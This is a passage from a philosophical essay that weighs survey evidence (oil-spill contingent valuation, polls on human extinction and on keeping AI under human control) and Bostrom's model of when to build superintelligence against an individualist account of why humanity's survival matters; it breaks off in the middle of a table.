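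Interviewers visited a random sample of homes across the United States and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75 per cent. Each interview took about forty minutes. The interviewers showed people maps and photographs, but no photographs of oiled birds. They explained that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no species was in danger of extinction, and that the bird populations would probably recover within three to five years.

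The interviewers then described a plan to prevent another such spill over the next ten years. Two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound, and each household would pay a one-time extra tax to fund this. They mentioned some reasons for voting against the plan, such as having more important uses for the money, and asked people how they would vote. Support was 67 per cent at a price of $10, 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120.

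After a follow-up question at a higher or lower price, the researchers estimated that half of households would pay at least $30.30. There were roughly 91 million English-speaking households, so the total was about $2.8 billion:

91 million × $30.30 ≈ $2.8 billion

The average was higher than this midpoint, or median, because some people would pay far more than others. About 9 per cent would pay over $250, while 29 per cent wouldn't pay even $5. The researchers' most cautious estimate of the average, $53.60, gives a total of $4.87 billion.

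An individualist should use the average rather than the median, because only the average gives the right total when multiplied by the number of people. The median is the highest tax that half of households would accept, and it stays the same even if the people who care most come to care more. In Irena's town, the median weight that people give to humanity's survival is 1, because most residents are neither parents nor specialists, while the average is 1.8.

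But money is an imperfect measure of how much people care. Carson and colleagues found that people with higher incomes would pay more, and paying $100 is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person. A total in dollars therefore gives extra weight to the wishes of the rich, much as Mrs Buck's oil shares gave extra weight to hers.

Most of the loss seems to have fallen on people who were not about to visit the Sound. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, cites an estimate of only $4 million for the recreation trips the spill spoiled. Exxon spent over $2 billion on response and restoration, then settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion. The Coast Guard introduced a plan much like the one in the survey. When a tanker later had steering trouble and came within about 100 feet of the rocks, an escort ship pushed it away.

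### The panel's rules and a second spill

Researchers sponsored by Exxon concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then asked a panel led by the Nobel-winning economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the method. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that a good survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". They did not conclude that a survey could settle the amount of damages.

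The panel recommended interviewing a random sample, preferably face to face, and asking people to vote on a tax. Asking for the most they would pay invites exaggeration, because people can name a large sum without having to pay it. Interviewers should remind people that they could spend the money on other things and that other, undamaged places exist. They should also let people decline to vote, and ask voters for their reasons. The panel would consider a survey unreliable if many people refused to take part, misunderstood the task or didn't believe that the damage would heal. It would also consider a survey unreliable if the amount of damage made too little difference to people's answers.

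The panel acknowledged that the right measure of a loss that has already happened is the least compensation people would accept, but it preferred to ask what people would pay because the answers are usually lower and less prone to exaggeration. The choice would matter even more for humanity's future. Asking Joan what she would pay for humanity to survive treats its survival as something she has to buy. If people are already entitled to it, it would be better to ask what they would accept to give it up, and many might refuse any sum.

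A larger survey followed BP's Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, which released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Economists working for the government had interviewers ask 3,656 adults to vote on a programme that would prevent similar damage from another spill within the next fifteen years. A one-time tax of between $15 and $435 would fund it. The economists estimated that the average household would pay at least $153, or $17.2 billion across about 112.6 million households. BP's settlement included $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, but the reasoning behind that figure is confidential.

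### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon had also hired economists to test the method. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shopping mall visitors how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of migratory birds. Some read that 2,000 birds would otherwise die, while others read 20,000 or 200,000. On average, people were willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that Exxon hadn't influenced the study's design.

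Carson, who led the Alaska study, thinks this result is less damaging than it looks. The first version of the questionnaire also gave the share of all the birds that would die as "much less than 1%", and the last version gave it as "about 2%". Anyone thinking about the health of the population could reasonably see little difference between the two. Michael Hanemann, another member of the Alaska team, repeated the study with shares of 1 and 10 per cent and found that people would pay considerably more to prevent the larger loss. Carson also found thirty other tests in which people offered more for a larger benefit.

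The Deepwater Horizon survey included such a test. One group voted on preventing damage to marshes, birds and recreation, and its average household would pay at least $136. For a second group, the list also included dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles, and the figure rose to $153. So people would pay more to prevent the extra damage, but only an eighth more.

Critics proposed a stricter test. What people would pay for two things together should equal what they would pay for the first, plus what they would pay for the second once they had the first. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, knew of no survey that had passed. Carson answers that students in an experiment failed the same test with coffee and pizza, which they bought regularly. This suggests that the inconsistency isn't peculiar to surveys about nature, but the survey answers are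 still inconsistent. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, concluded that people are often "inventing their answers on the fly". Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, replied that Hausman had reviewed the evidence selectively and that the debate was still open.

Insensitivity to numbers matters for extinction too, even though there is only one humanity to lose. Nobody can guarantee humanity's survival, so a realistic survey would ask what people would pay to make extinction slightly less likely, and Carson accepts that people often misunderstand small risks. Suppose people would pay $100 to reduce the risk by one in a thousand, and the same amount to reduce it by one in a million. Dividing the payment by the reduction in risk implies that humanity's survival is worth $100,000 to each of them in the first case and $100 million in the second.

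Surveys that ask about one cause at a time create a further difficulty. Arrow and colleagues doubted that a household would pay $50, or even $5, to prevent each kind of environmental damage a survey might describe, since the total could use up a large part of its income. Carson points out that people sensibly offer less for causes later in a list, because they have already given up money for earlier ones. An individualist would therefore need to know what people would pay for humanity's survival after paying for everything else they want. Sobel's autonomy principle deals with this by giving each person a fixed amount of weight to divide among all her concerns.

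None of this justifies treating existence value as zero. An article in Choices (1993) argued that such losses belong in damages in principle, and that the only reasons to leave them out are practical. For a court deciding what an oil company owes, a rough figure may well be better than none. But the individualist wants to compare humanity's fate with other things people care about, and a thousandfold error could easily reverse that comparison.

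### Paying for the good feeling

The critics suggested that people would pay similar amounts to save very different numbers of birds because they were paying for the "warm glow" of having done something good. Saving 2,000 birds may give as much of a glow as saving 200,000.

Carson, Flores and Meade (2000), in *Contingent Valuation*, reply that economists count whatever people value, regardless of their motives. They also describe a test of whether people voted for the Alaska plan to please the interviewer. Half the respondents answered in the usual way, while the other half wrote down their votes and put them in a locked ballot box. The votes of the two groups did not differ significantly.

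The reply about motives doesn't help an individualist who wants to explain why extinction would be bad. If Joan gives £50 to a charity that prevents pandemics and all she wants is the warm glow of giving, she gets what she wants even if the charity achieves nothing. The individualist needs evidence that people want the result.

The Alaska survey provides some evidence that respondents cared about preventing the damage itself. People who thought the escort ships would prevent none of the damage were willing to pay much less than people who thought the ships would prevent most of it. Someone who wanted only to feel generous would have had less reason to care whether the plan worked. Sagoff could still object that many of these votes expressed people's judgements as citizens rather than their wants.

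Generosity can also distort the total. Suppose Marta and Leo would each get $10 of enjoyment from a cleaner lake, and a dollar's benefit to one of them is worth 50 cents to the other. Cleaning the lake would cost each of them $12. If Marta thinks about Leo's enjoyment but forgets that he must also pay, she will offer up to $15, and Leo will do the same. The clean-up then seems to be worth $30, more than its cost of $24, although it would produce only $20 of enjoyment. If each remembers that the other would lose $2 overall, both will vote against it.

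Carson, Flores and Meade list three cases in which the problem doesn't arise. People may care about animals or ecosystems but not about other people's enjoyment. They may want other people to have a clean lake, even if those people would prefer something else. Or they may know what the plan would cost everyone else, as voters do when everyone has to pay the same tax. Joan's hope isn't about her neighbours' enjoyment, so the problem hardly affects it.

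### Eight million lives

Suppose economists solved these problems and found that each of the world's 8 billion people gives humanity's fate a thousandth of the weight of their own life. For someone with fifty years left, this means that humanity's survival matters as much to her as about eighteen more days of life. Added up, these small weights equal 8 million lives:

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000

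The equivalent of 8 million lives is far more than Americans offered for Prince William Sound. If we value a life at a round $10 million, the $4.87 billion they offered is equivalent to 487 lives. Losing 8 million lives would be one of the worst disasters in history. A holist may still find 8 million too low, because it makes a painless end to humanity only a thousandth as bad as the loss of all 8 billion lives.

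Others object to adding up small concerns at all. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines that equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, but the match won't end for another hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because he compares people's complaints one at a time and no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's. If we added the viewers' disappointments together, enough viewers would outweigh Jones. The philosopher J. Hart notes that this would be true even if each viewer's loss were no worse than a passing itch.

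Never adding up people's claims also seems wrong. Many think we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, offers a principle meant to keep this judgement without letting a multitude of very minor harms outweigh a death. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, explains how the principle works.

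1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off she would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, taking their strength into account.

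Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Wishes worth a thousandth of a life would then be irrelevant when someone's life is at stake, so 8 billion people's hopes for humanity, or even 8 trillion people's, couldn't justify letting one person die. Most of the theories that exclude the stranger's recovery from your own good also imply that humanity's survival wouldn't affect Joan's well-being, so she wouldn't even have a claim under the first step.

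### Replies to the limit on adding

Voorhoeve's limit matters only when someone has a strong claim on the other side. If humanity's survival required killing Jones, the limit would protect him. But humanity might end painlessly because nobody would pay a small tax to prevent it. The competing claims would then be small too, so an individualist who accepted Voorhoeve's principle could still add up everyone's hopes for humanity's survival.

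Many real choices also fall between these two cases. Few people object to building a television network, even though an accident will probably kill a worker somewhere. Each worker faces only a small risk, and nobody knows in advance who will die. Similarly, moving money from hospitals to preventing pandemics might slightly raise many patients' risk of death. If a patient's claim depends on how much her own risk rises, it may be weak enough for Joan's hope to be relevant. If her claim instead depends on the harm to whoever dies, it is at least as strong as Jones's.

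Critics also argue that limited aggregation is inconsistent. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart discusses a dilemma that Joe Horton raised. Either a losing group can overtake the winning group even though it gains fewer and weaker claims than the winning group does, or two groups that would each win separately can lose when combined. The following example uses the same one-fifth rule to show how the second result can occur.

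| Choice | Group A | Group B | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One claim of 100 | One claim of 90 | A |
| Second | 1,000 claims of 10 | Three claims of 40 | A |
| Both together | One of 100 and 1,000 of 10 | One of 90 and three of 40 | B |

In the second choice, the claims of 10 are relevant because they are a quarter as strong as the claims of 40. When the choices are combined, the claims of 10 compete with a claim of 90 and are no longer relevant. Group A then has 100 points and Group B has 210. Hart thinks the first horn would be devastating but that limited aggregation can avoid it. Hart considers the second horn unavoidable but acceptable.

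The result is strange because it can depend on whether we make two decisions together or separately. But someone who adds up every claim has to leave Jones in pain if enough people are watching football. An individualist who wants humanity's survival to be worth 8 million lives has to decide which result is easier to accept.

### When everyone has something to lose

Even if we add up everyone's claims, a large population makes a difference only in some comparisons. The $2.8 billion for Prince William Sound was large compared with one company's interests because it combined small losses from 91 million households. But each household voting on the escort ships had to compare its own concern for the Sound with its own tax bill. If the tax were $60 and saving the Sound were worth $30 to each household, the plan would leave every household worse off, however many households there were.

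The same is true of humanity's survival. Suppose each of 8 billion people values it at a thousandth of a life, for a total of 8 million lives. That outweighs saving a million patients, but not giving everyone an extra year of life. For someone with fifty years left, an extra year is worth a fiftieth of a life, or twenty times as much.

| At stake | People | Weight for each, in lives | Total, in lives |
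|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival | 8 billion | 0.001 | 8 million |
| The lives of a million patients | 1 million | 1 | 1 million |
| An extra year for everyone | 8 billion | 0.02 | 160 million |

The extra year carries twenty times the weight. In general, if N people each give humanity's survival a weight of h and a longer life a weight of l, the totals are N × h and N × l. N cancels, so only h and l matter. If people's weights differ, we compare the averages.

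Limiting aggregation wouldn't change this result. In the example, every person would choose the extra year over humanity's survival, so nobody could complain that the others had outvoted her.

The number of people affected matters again if only some would live longer. If an extra year is worth 0.02 of a life to each person who gains it, giving one to 400 million people would exactly balance everyone's concern for humanity, so the extra years would outweigh that concern if more than one person in twenty received them. Counting the dead would also strengthen the case for humanity's survival. Without them, an individualist who wants humanity's survival to outweigh a longer life for everyone has to show that people care more about that survival than about living longer.

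## What surveys find about human extinction and control over AI

The simplest way to find out whether people care more about humanity's survival than about living longer is to ask them. Hardly anyone did this before 2019. Since then, psychologists have asked people how bad extinction would be, and pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI. The results give a fair idea of how many people care about humanity's fate, but a much poorer idea of how strongly.

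### How bad people think extinction would be

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. In three of the studies, participants judged whether human extinction in the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. Between 66 and 70 per cent of each group said it would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent said neither, and fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good. Chinese and American participants gave similar answers.

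In the individualist's sum, people who answer "neither" are like Pilar, who has no preference, and people who answer "good" count on the other side, as Karl does. The earlier figure of 8 million lives assumed that all 8 billion people wanted humanity to survive and gave its survival a thousandth of the weight of their own life. Suppose instead that the world divided as an American group did in 2024, with 66.1 per cent saying "bad" and 6.8 per cent "good", and that everyone with a view held it equally strongly. The total would then be about 4.7 million lives:

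8 billion × (0.661 − 0.068) × 0.001 ≈ 4.7 million

This is a modest change compared with what would happen if the thousandth turned out to be a hundredth, or a millionth.

The participants came from online panels, so the exact percentages may not hold for either country. More importantly, most participants assumed that extinction would come through a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone alive. The average participant was under forty, so a catastrophe in the next hundred years could easily kill them or their children, and wanting to avoid that isn't a remote preference. Participants also tended to think that a painless extinction would be bad, though less bad than a painful one. This finding gives the individualist more support, but even a painless extinction could cut short the lives of people who wanted to go on living.

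The researchers also asked Americans to rate the strength of several reasons. The highest-rated were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. Progress and duty fit Joan's hope for the year 2500 better than pain does. But a person can believe we have this duty without losing anything herself if we fail in it. These answers may be judgements, like those of Sagoff's students about the ski resort.

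### Sixth out of eight

When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that governments and society should make reducing the risk their very highest priority. Another group of 251 Americans ranked extinction against seven other issues. On average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead only of transportation and car crashes. Rankings varied more for extinction than for any other issue, so some people probably put it near the top and others put it last.

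People might give extinction a low rank even if they strongly want to prevent it, because they think that nobody could or that it is very unlikely. Few seem to have thought it unpreventable, since 92 per cent believed humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. They didn't think it very unlikely either, as the median estimate of the chance of extinction in the next hundred years was 5 per cent among Americans and 15 per cent among Chinese participants. But when the researchers asked how high the chance would have to be for extinction to become the top priority, the median answers were higher, at 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China.

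These thresholds seem to offer a way of measuring how bad people think extinction would be. Suppose Joan thinks healthcare is the most important issue and gives it an importance of 30. She judges the importance of a risk by multiplying its probability by how bad the outcome would be. If extinction would matter as much to her as healthcare at a probability of 30 per cent, she must give it a badness of 100:

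badness = 30 ÷ 0.30 = 100

At a probability of 5 per cent, its importance is only 5, so she puts healthcare first.

An experiment with 1,000 Americans casts doubt on this method. Before giving their threshold for extinction, half of them answered a similar question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. By the formula, this would raise the badness of extinction from 150 to about 316. Yet both groups gave almost the same answers when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five other issues. If the thresholds had measured how much people cared about extinction, such a large change should have affected their priorities.

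In another experiment, some of the 568 American participants took a short lesson in expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. The lesson explained, for instance, why it can be worth preparing for an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most of them understood it, and the researchers told them to apply it to extinction, but their thresholds and priorities were still about the same as those of the other participants. The only clear effect was that they gave lower estimates of the risk, with a median of 5 per cent instead of 12.

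Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. An individualist might welcome this, because people would then have settled preferences to count. But the average priorities differed between the two experiments. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the other issues) to 3 (strongly favouring the prevention of extinction), the average was slightly above 0.5 in the first experiment and about −0.7 in the second. The experiments took place two months apart and used the same five other issues. Perhaps people in the first experiment leaned towards preventing extinction because they had just imagined a risk that would kill everyone in the world.

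### Killing 80 per cent or everyone

How people rank extinction against healthcare depends partly on their views about probability and about what governments can do. A thought experiment by Parfit avoids both. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the step from peace to 99 per cent was bigger, but he thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was much bigger, because only that step ends humanity.

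Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put this question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They replaced 99 per cent with 80 per cent, to make humanity's recovery more plausible, and wrote five versions of the question. Each participant read one version and ranked its three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and 100 per cent last then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80 per cent or from 80 to 100 per cent. The table gives the share of them who chose the second step.

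| Version | What the catastrophe does | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Kills 80 or 100 per cent of people | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | Kills 80 or 100 per cent of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | Leaves 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Salience | Kills people, with a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it goes extinct | 50% | 39% |
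| Utopia | Kills people, but unless everyone dies, humanity eventually has a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people answering the control version focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The sterilization version matters most for an individualist because it ends humanity without killing anyone, as in Scheffler's infertile world. In Britain, it doubled the share who thought the last step was worse. In the United States, the increase was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may have been due to chance.

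Most people in both countries still thought it was worse to sterilize the first 80 per cent than the rest. This doesn't show that they were indifferent to humanity's survival. Let each percentage point of people who can't have children count as 1, and let H be how bad it is, in addition, for humanity to end. The step from nobody to 80 per cent then counts as 80, and the step from 80 per cent to everyone counts as 20 + H. The last step is worse only if H is more than 60:

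20 + H > 80

So someone could think the end of humanity would be as bad as infertility for half the world's people and still give the majority's answer.

In the control version, nearly a quarter of the British participants thought the last step was worse, even though each percentage point meant about 80 million deaths. By the same arithmetic, this implies that the end of humanity, apart from the killing, would be worse than the deaths of nearly 5 billion people. For individual preferences to add up to that much, the average person would have to give humanity's survival more than 60 per cent of the weight they give their own life. Irena might, but it is hard to believe that most people would. These participants were more likely judging how bad the outcome would be, including the loss of everyone who might have lived later, than reporting their own stake in it.

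The results for the utopia version support the same conclusion, since far more people minded the last step when it meant losing a happy future. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues also found that people who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse. These answers fit two explanations. People may value the happy lives that others would have had, in which case nobody alive need lose anything. Or they may want humanity to last only if it goes well, which is a conditional wish of their own that an individualist can count.

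Even the sterilization version doesn't isolate people's wishes about a future they won't see, because the sterilization happens immediately and many of those affected would want children. A researcher could avoid this by asking about the secret virus that sterilizes only people born after 2150. Anyone who still minded the last step most would be concerned about something beyond their own life and hopes of becoming a parent.

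*Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) analysed surveys of 109,513 people in 34 European countries, conducted between 2009 and 2011. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that we need reforms to benefit future generations "even if that means making some sacrifices now". More than half agreed in every country except Latvia, where 48 per cent did, and in most countries the figure was above 70 per cent. People on the left and right gave much the same answers. But the statement doesn't specify how large the sacrifices are or who makes them, and it presupposes that there will be future generations. Someone could agree because they want their grandchildren to live well, yet have no view on whether people should exist in 2500.

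### Keeping AI under human control

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers.

The figures were slightly higher in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Of these, 84 per cent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI systems and that Congress should address it. In the same poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems.

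A statement is easy to agree with when it comes with no argument against it. According to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on the same poll, most of the poll's policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it. The three statements about control came with no objection. When the pollsters asked about shared international safety standards and gave arguments on both sides, support was 55 per cent. Because that is a different policy, the objections may not explain the whole gap between this figure and support for the three statements.

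The form of the question also affects answers about extinction. Schubert and colleagues surveyed 183 Americans, who on average rated funding to reduce extinction risk as more important than funding for areas such as education and health care. In Coleman and colleagues' survey, education and health care both ranked above reducing extinction risk.

Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a starker contrast. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Although 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and did. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made little difference to voters' priorities,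 since roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it named AI, compared with roughly one in eighteen of all other voters.

It doesn't follow that these voters care little about humanity. If AI caused human extinction in their lifetimes, they would die too, and they presumably care a good deal about staying alive. Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives. These voters may also doubt that any politician would do much about the danger, or believe in it less firmly than their answer suggests.

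### Control for its own sake

People might want control over AI only because they fear what AI would do without it. Someone with only this reason would not object to a future in which AI systems secretly ran everything and treated everyone well, but Ruth would, because she wants people to direct their own civilization. Both would say that AI should stay under human control and have an off switch, so their poll answers don't show which reason they have.

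Many people seem to want restrictions mainly as a means to safety. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, 63 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, including some to prevent AI from evading human control, only 21 per cent chose the ban.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. Forty per cent wanted development of expert-level AI halted until it was shown to be safe and controllable, and 17 per cent said nobody should ever develop it. Some of the 17 per cent may be like Ruth, but others may doubt that anyone could make it safe. Participants' highest-rated reasons against advanced AI included human enfeeblement and extinction. Worrying about enfeeblement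 comes closer than worrying about extinction to wanting people to run their own affairs, though a weakened humanity would also be less safe.

"Human control" can also mean control by a few humans. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If those leaders kept perfect control of their systems and everyone else had no say, that would still count as human control under the wording of many poll questions, but it wouldn't satisfy Ruth.

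A survey question about medical scans comes closest to testing whether people want humans involved for their own sake. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading scans. Only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone, 81 per cent wanted both, and 14 per cent wanted only a human. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributed this to a lack of trust in AI. Someone who cares only about accuracy could also reasonably want both, since a second reader might catch mistakes the first one missed. Concern for accuracy is less able to explain why 14 per cent chose only the less accurate reader, though some of them may not have accepted the premise that the AI was better.

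People are also reluctant to let AI decide things for others. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Around half thought it should have no part in such decisions. Respondents may think that a person deserves to have another person decide, or they may expect AI to decide badly. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22 per cent of 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 agreed that generative AI systems could make the right decisions without supervision. If people are reluctant because they distrust AI's decisions, their reluctance could fade as the systems improve.

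Eom and colleagues also asked about objections that don't depend on how well AI performs. About 29 per cent agreed that "Humanity should not have the power to create artificial intelligence", and about a quarter thought it wrong to create AI whatever the benefits. These people might still object if AI proved safe. But someone could have religious objections to creating AI without minding who governs.

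Wanting control for its own sake is easier to recognize in a particular activity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) gives the example of Formula 1 drivers who have complained about AI's role in deciding how their engines deliver power at critical moments. A driver might object to this even if it made the car faster, because he wants to win the race by his own driving. But that wish is about his own driving, and he could have it without caring who directs civilization after he dies. If he wanted only to feel in control, as the title puts it, a convincing illusion would satisfy him.

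### A question that would separate them

A survey could get closer to what the individualist needs by asking about two equally happy futures in 2400, one run by people and one secretly run by AI systems. Respondents would say which future they prefer and how much of their own life they would give up to get it. Suppose Ruth expects to live another fifty years, or 600 months, and would give up one month for the future run by people, but not two. Having people in charge would then be worth between 1/600 and 1/300 of the rest of her life to her.

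Respondents might struggle to accept that the AI systems would go on treating everyone well, and those who didn't accept it would be answering a question about safety again. Their answers might also change from month to month, which researchers could check by asking the same people twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with 1,241 adults in the spring and summer of 2026, asking how AI would affect the United States over the next ten years, though not about human control. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. People hear about AI's effects all the time, but most have probably never thought about who should be in charge in 2400, so their answers to that question could well be less stable.

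## Bostrom's calculation of when to build superintelligence

Hardly anyone has had to weigh years of their own life against humanity's future, but decisions about AI could require it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, if it might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. His earlier work emphasized the vast number of people who could live in the future. In this paper he adopts a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and he adds up only what people alive today could gain or lose.

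Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill her, but without it she will soon die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for the people in it either.

This is awkward for someone who wants to explain concern about humanity's fate by what individuals want. Like her, Bostrom counts only individuals, and humanity's survival seems to have no weight in his calculation.

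### How a 97 per cent risk can lengthen lives

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth and the median age of the world's population. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. A person who always faced that risk would live for another 1,400 years or so on average:

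1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400

Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. Even a launch with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone would raise the average from 40 years to 140.

The limit is so high because life expectancy with superintelligence is 35 times as long as without it. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case in which AI adds only 20 years, which lowers the limit to 33 per cent. The limit also falls if people care less about distant years. With a discount of 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom uses in several of his models, the two life expectancies are worth about 33 and 18 years, and the limit is 44 per cent.

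People could also wait while researchers made AI safer. In his later models, Bostrom calculates when the loss from ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would exceed the gain from reducing the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, that point comes after only eight months. Without discounting, waits of more than a decade or so make sense only if the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is fairly slow. He summarises his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the necessary capabilities quickly and then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment, when they can test the actual system.

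Bostrom says none of this supports a particular policy by itself. He also told a critic that it would be misleading to say the simple model makes a 97 per cent risk "acceptable", since the model shows only that life expectancy would rise.

### Whose wish is it?

When Bostrom posted his paper on LessWrong, an online forum, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people care about more than life expectancy. He wrote that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may even want to live in a world they understand. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, agreed that a calculation for existing people can't assume they are indifferent to extinction. He was confident that almost any politician would call it catastrophic if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

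The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, likewise complains that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being and not their preferences. Häggström cares about future generations, but the calculation leaves out this concern.

Bostrom does discuss concern for others. An old man might want a later launch because his grandchildren have time to wait for a safer one. But younger people love their parents and grandparents, who may not live long enough to benefit from a late launch. Bostrom thinks the two kinds of concern roughly cancel out. A wish for humanity to survive wouldn't cancel out, because very few people want humanity to end.

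Bostrom agreed with Kulveit that people have this wish too, but replied that it belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimize the risk of extinction, which he had put off and might never write. In a footnote, he mentions that people may have "non-person-affecting preferences", such as preferences about possible future generations.

That label describes what the preference is about, but the person who has it is alive now. If Joan wants people to exist in 2500, and every preference counts towards a person's good, then extinction is bad for Joan. Her loss belongs in a calculation about existing people as much as the grandfather's does. Moving it to an analysis of future generations' interests would leave it out of both, because that analysis would cover only the interests of people who might live in 2500, and Joan's hope that they will exist is a present person's preference.

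Bostrom has a better defence. Most theories that imply a stranger's unseen recovery isn't good for you also imply that humanity's survival in 2500 isn't good for Joan. He could say that he is calculating what would be good for people, and that her hope, however sincere, isn't part of her own good. He would then need a reason to include the grandfather's concern, perhaps that the grandfather may live to see how his grandchildren fare.

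This defence doesn't work if we should respect people's wishes whether or not doing so benefits them. Häggström thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Kulveit similarly objected that the surgery analogy leaves no place for the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision herself and still want an analysis of the trade-offs. But if she cared about something besides how long she would live, she would want the analysis to cover that too.

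### Adding humanity's survival to the sum

We can add it. Let L₀ be the years a person has left without superintelligence, L₁ the years she would have with it, and v what humanity's survival is worth to her, measured in years of her own life. Assume for now that humanity is safe if nobody launches, and also safe if a launch succeeds. Her prospects are then:

Without a launch: L₀ + v

With a launch: (1 − x) × (L₁ + v)

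The launch is better for her if

x < (L₁ − L₀) ÷ (L₁ + v)

When v is zero, this is Bostrom's own result. The table shows how the limit changes as v rises, in his main case and in the case where AI adds only 20 years. The last column gives the best delay in his main case when the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

| What humanity's survival is worth to her | Highest acceptable risk if AI gives her 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if AI gives her 60 years | Best delay |
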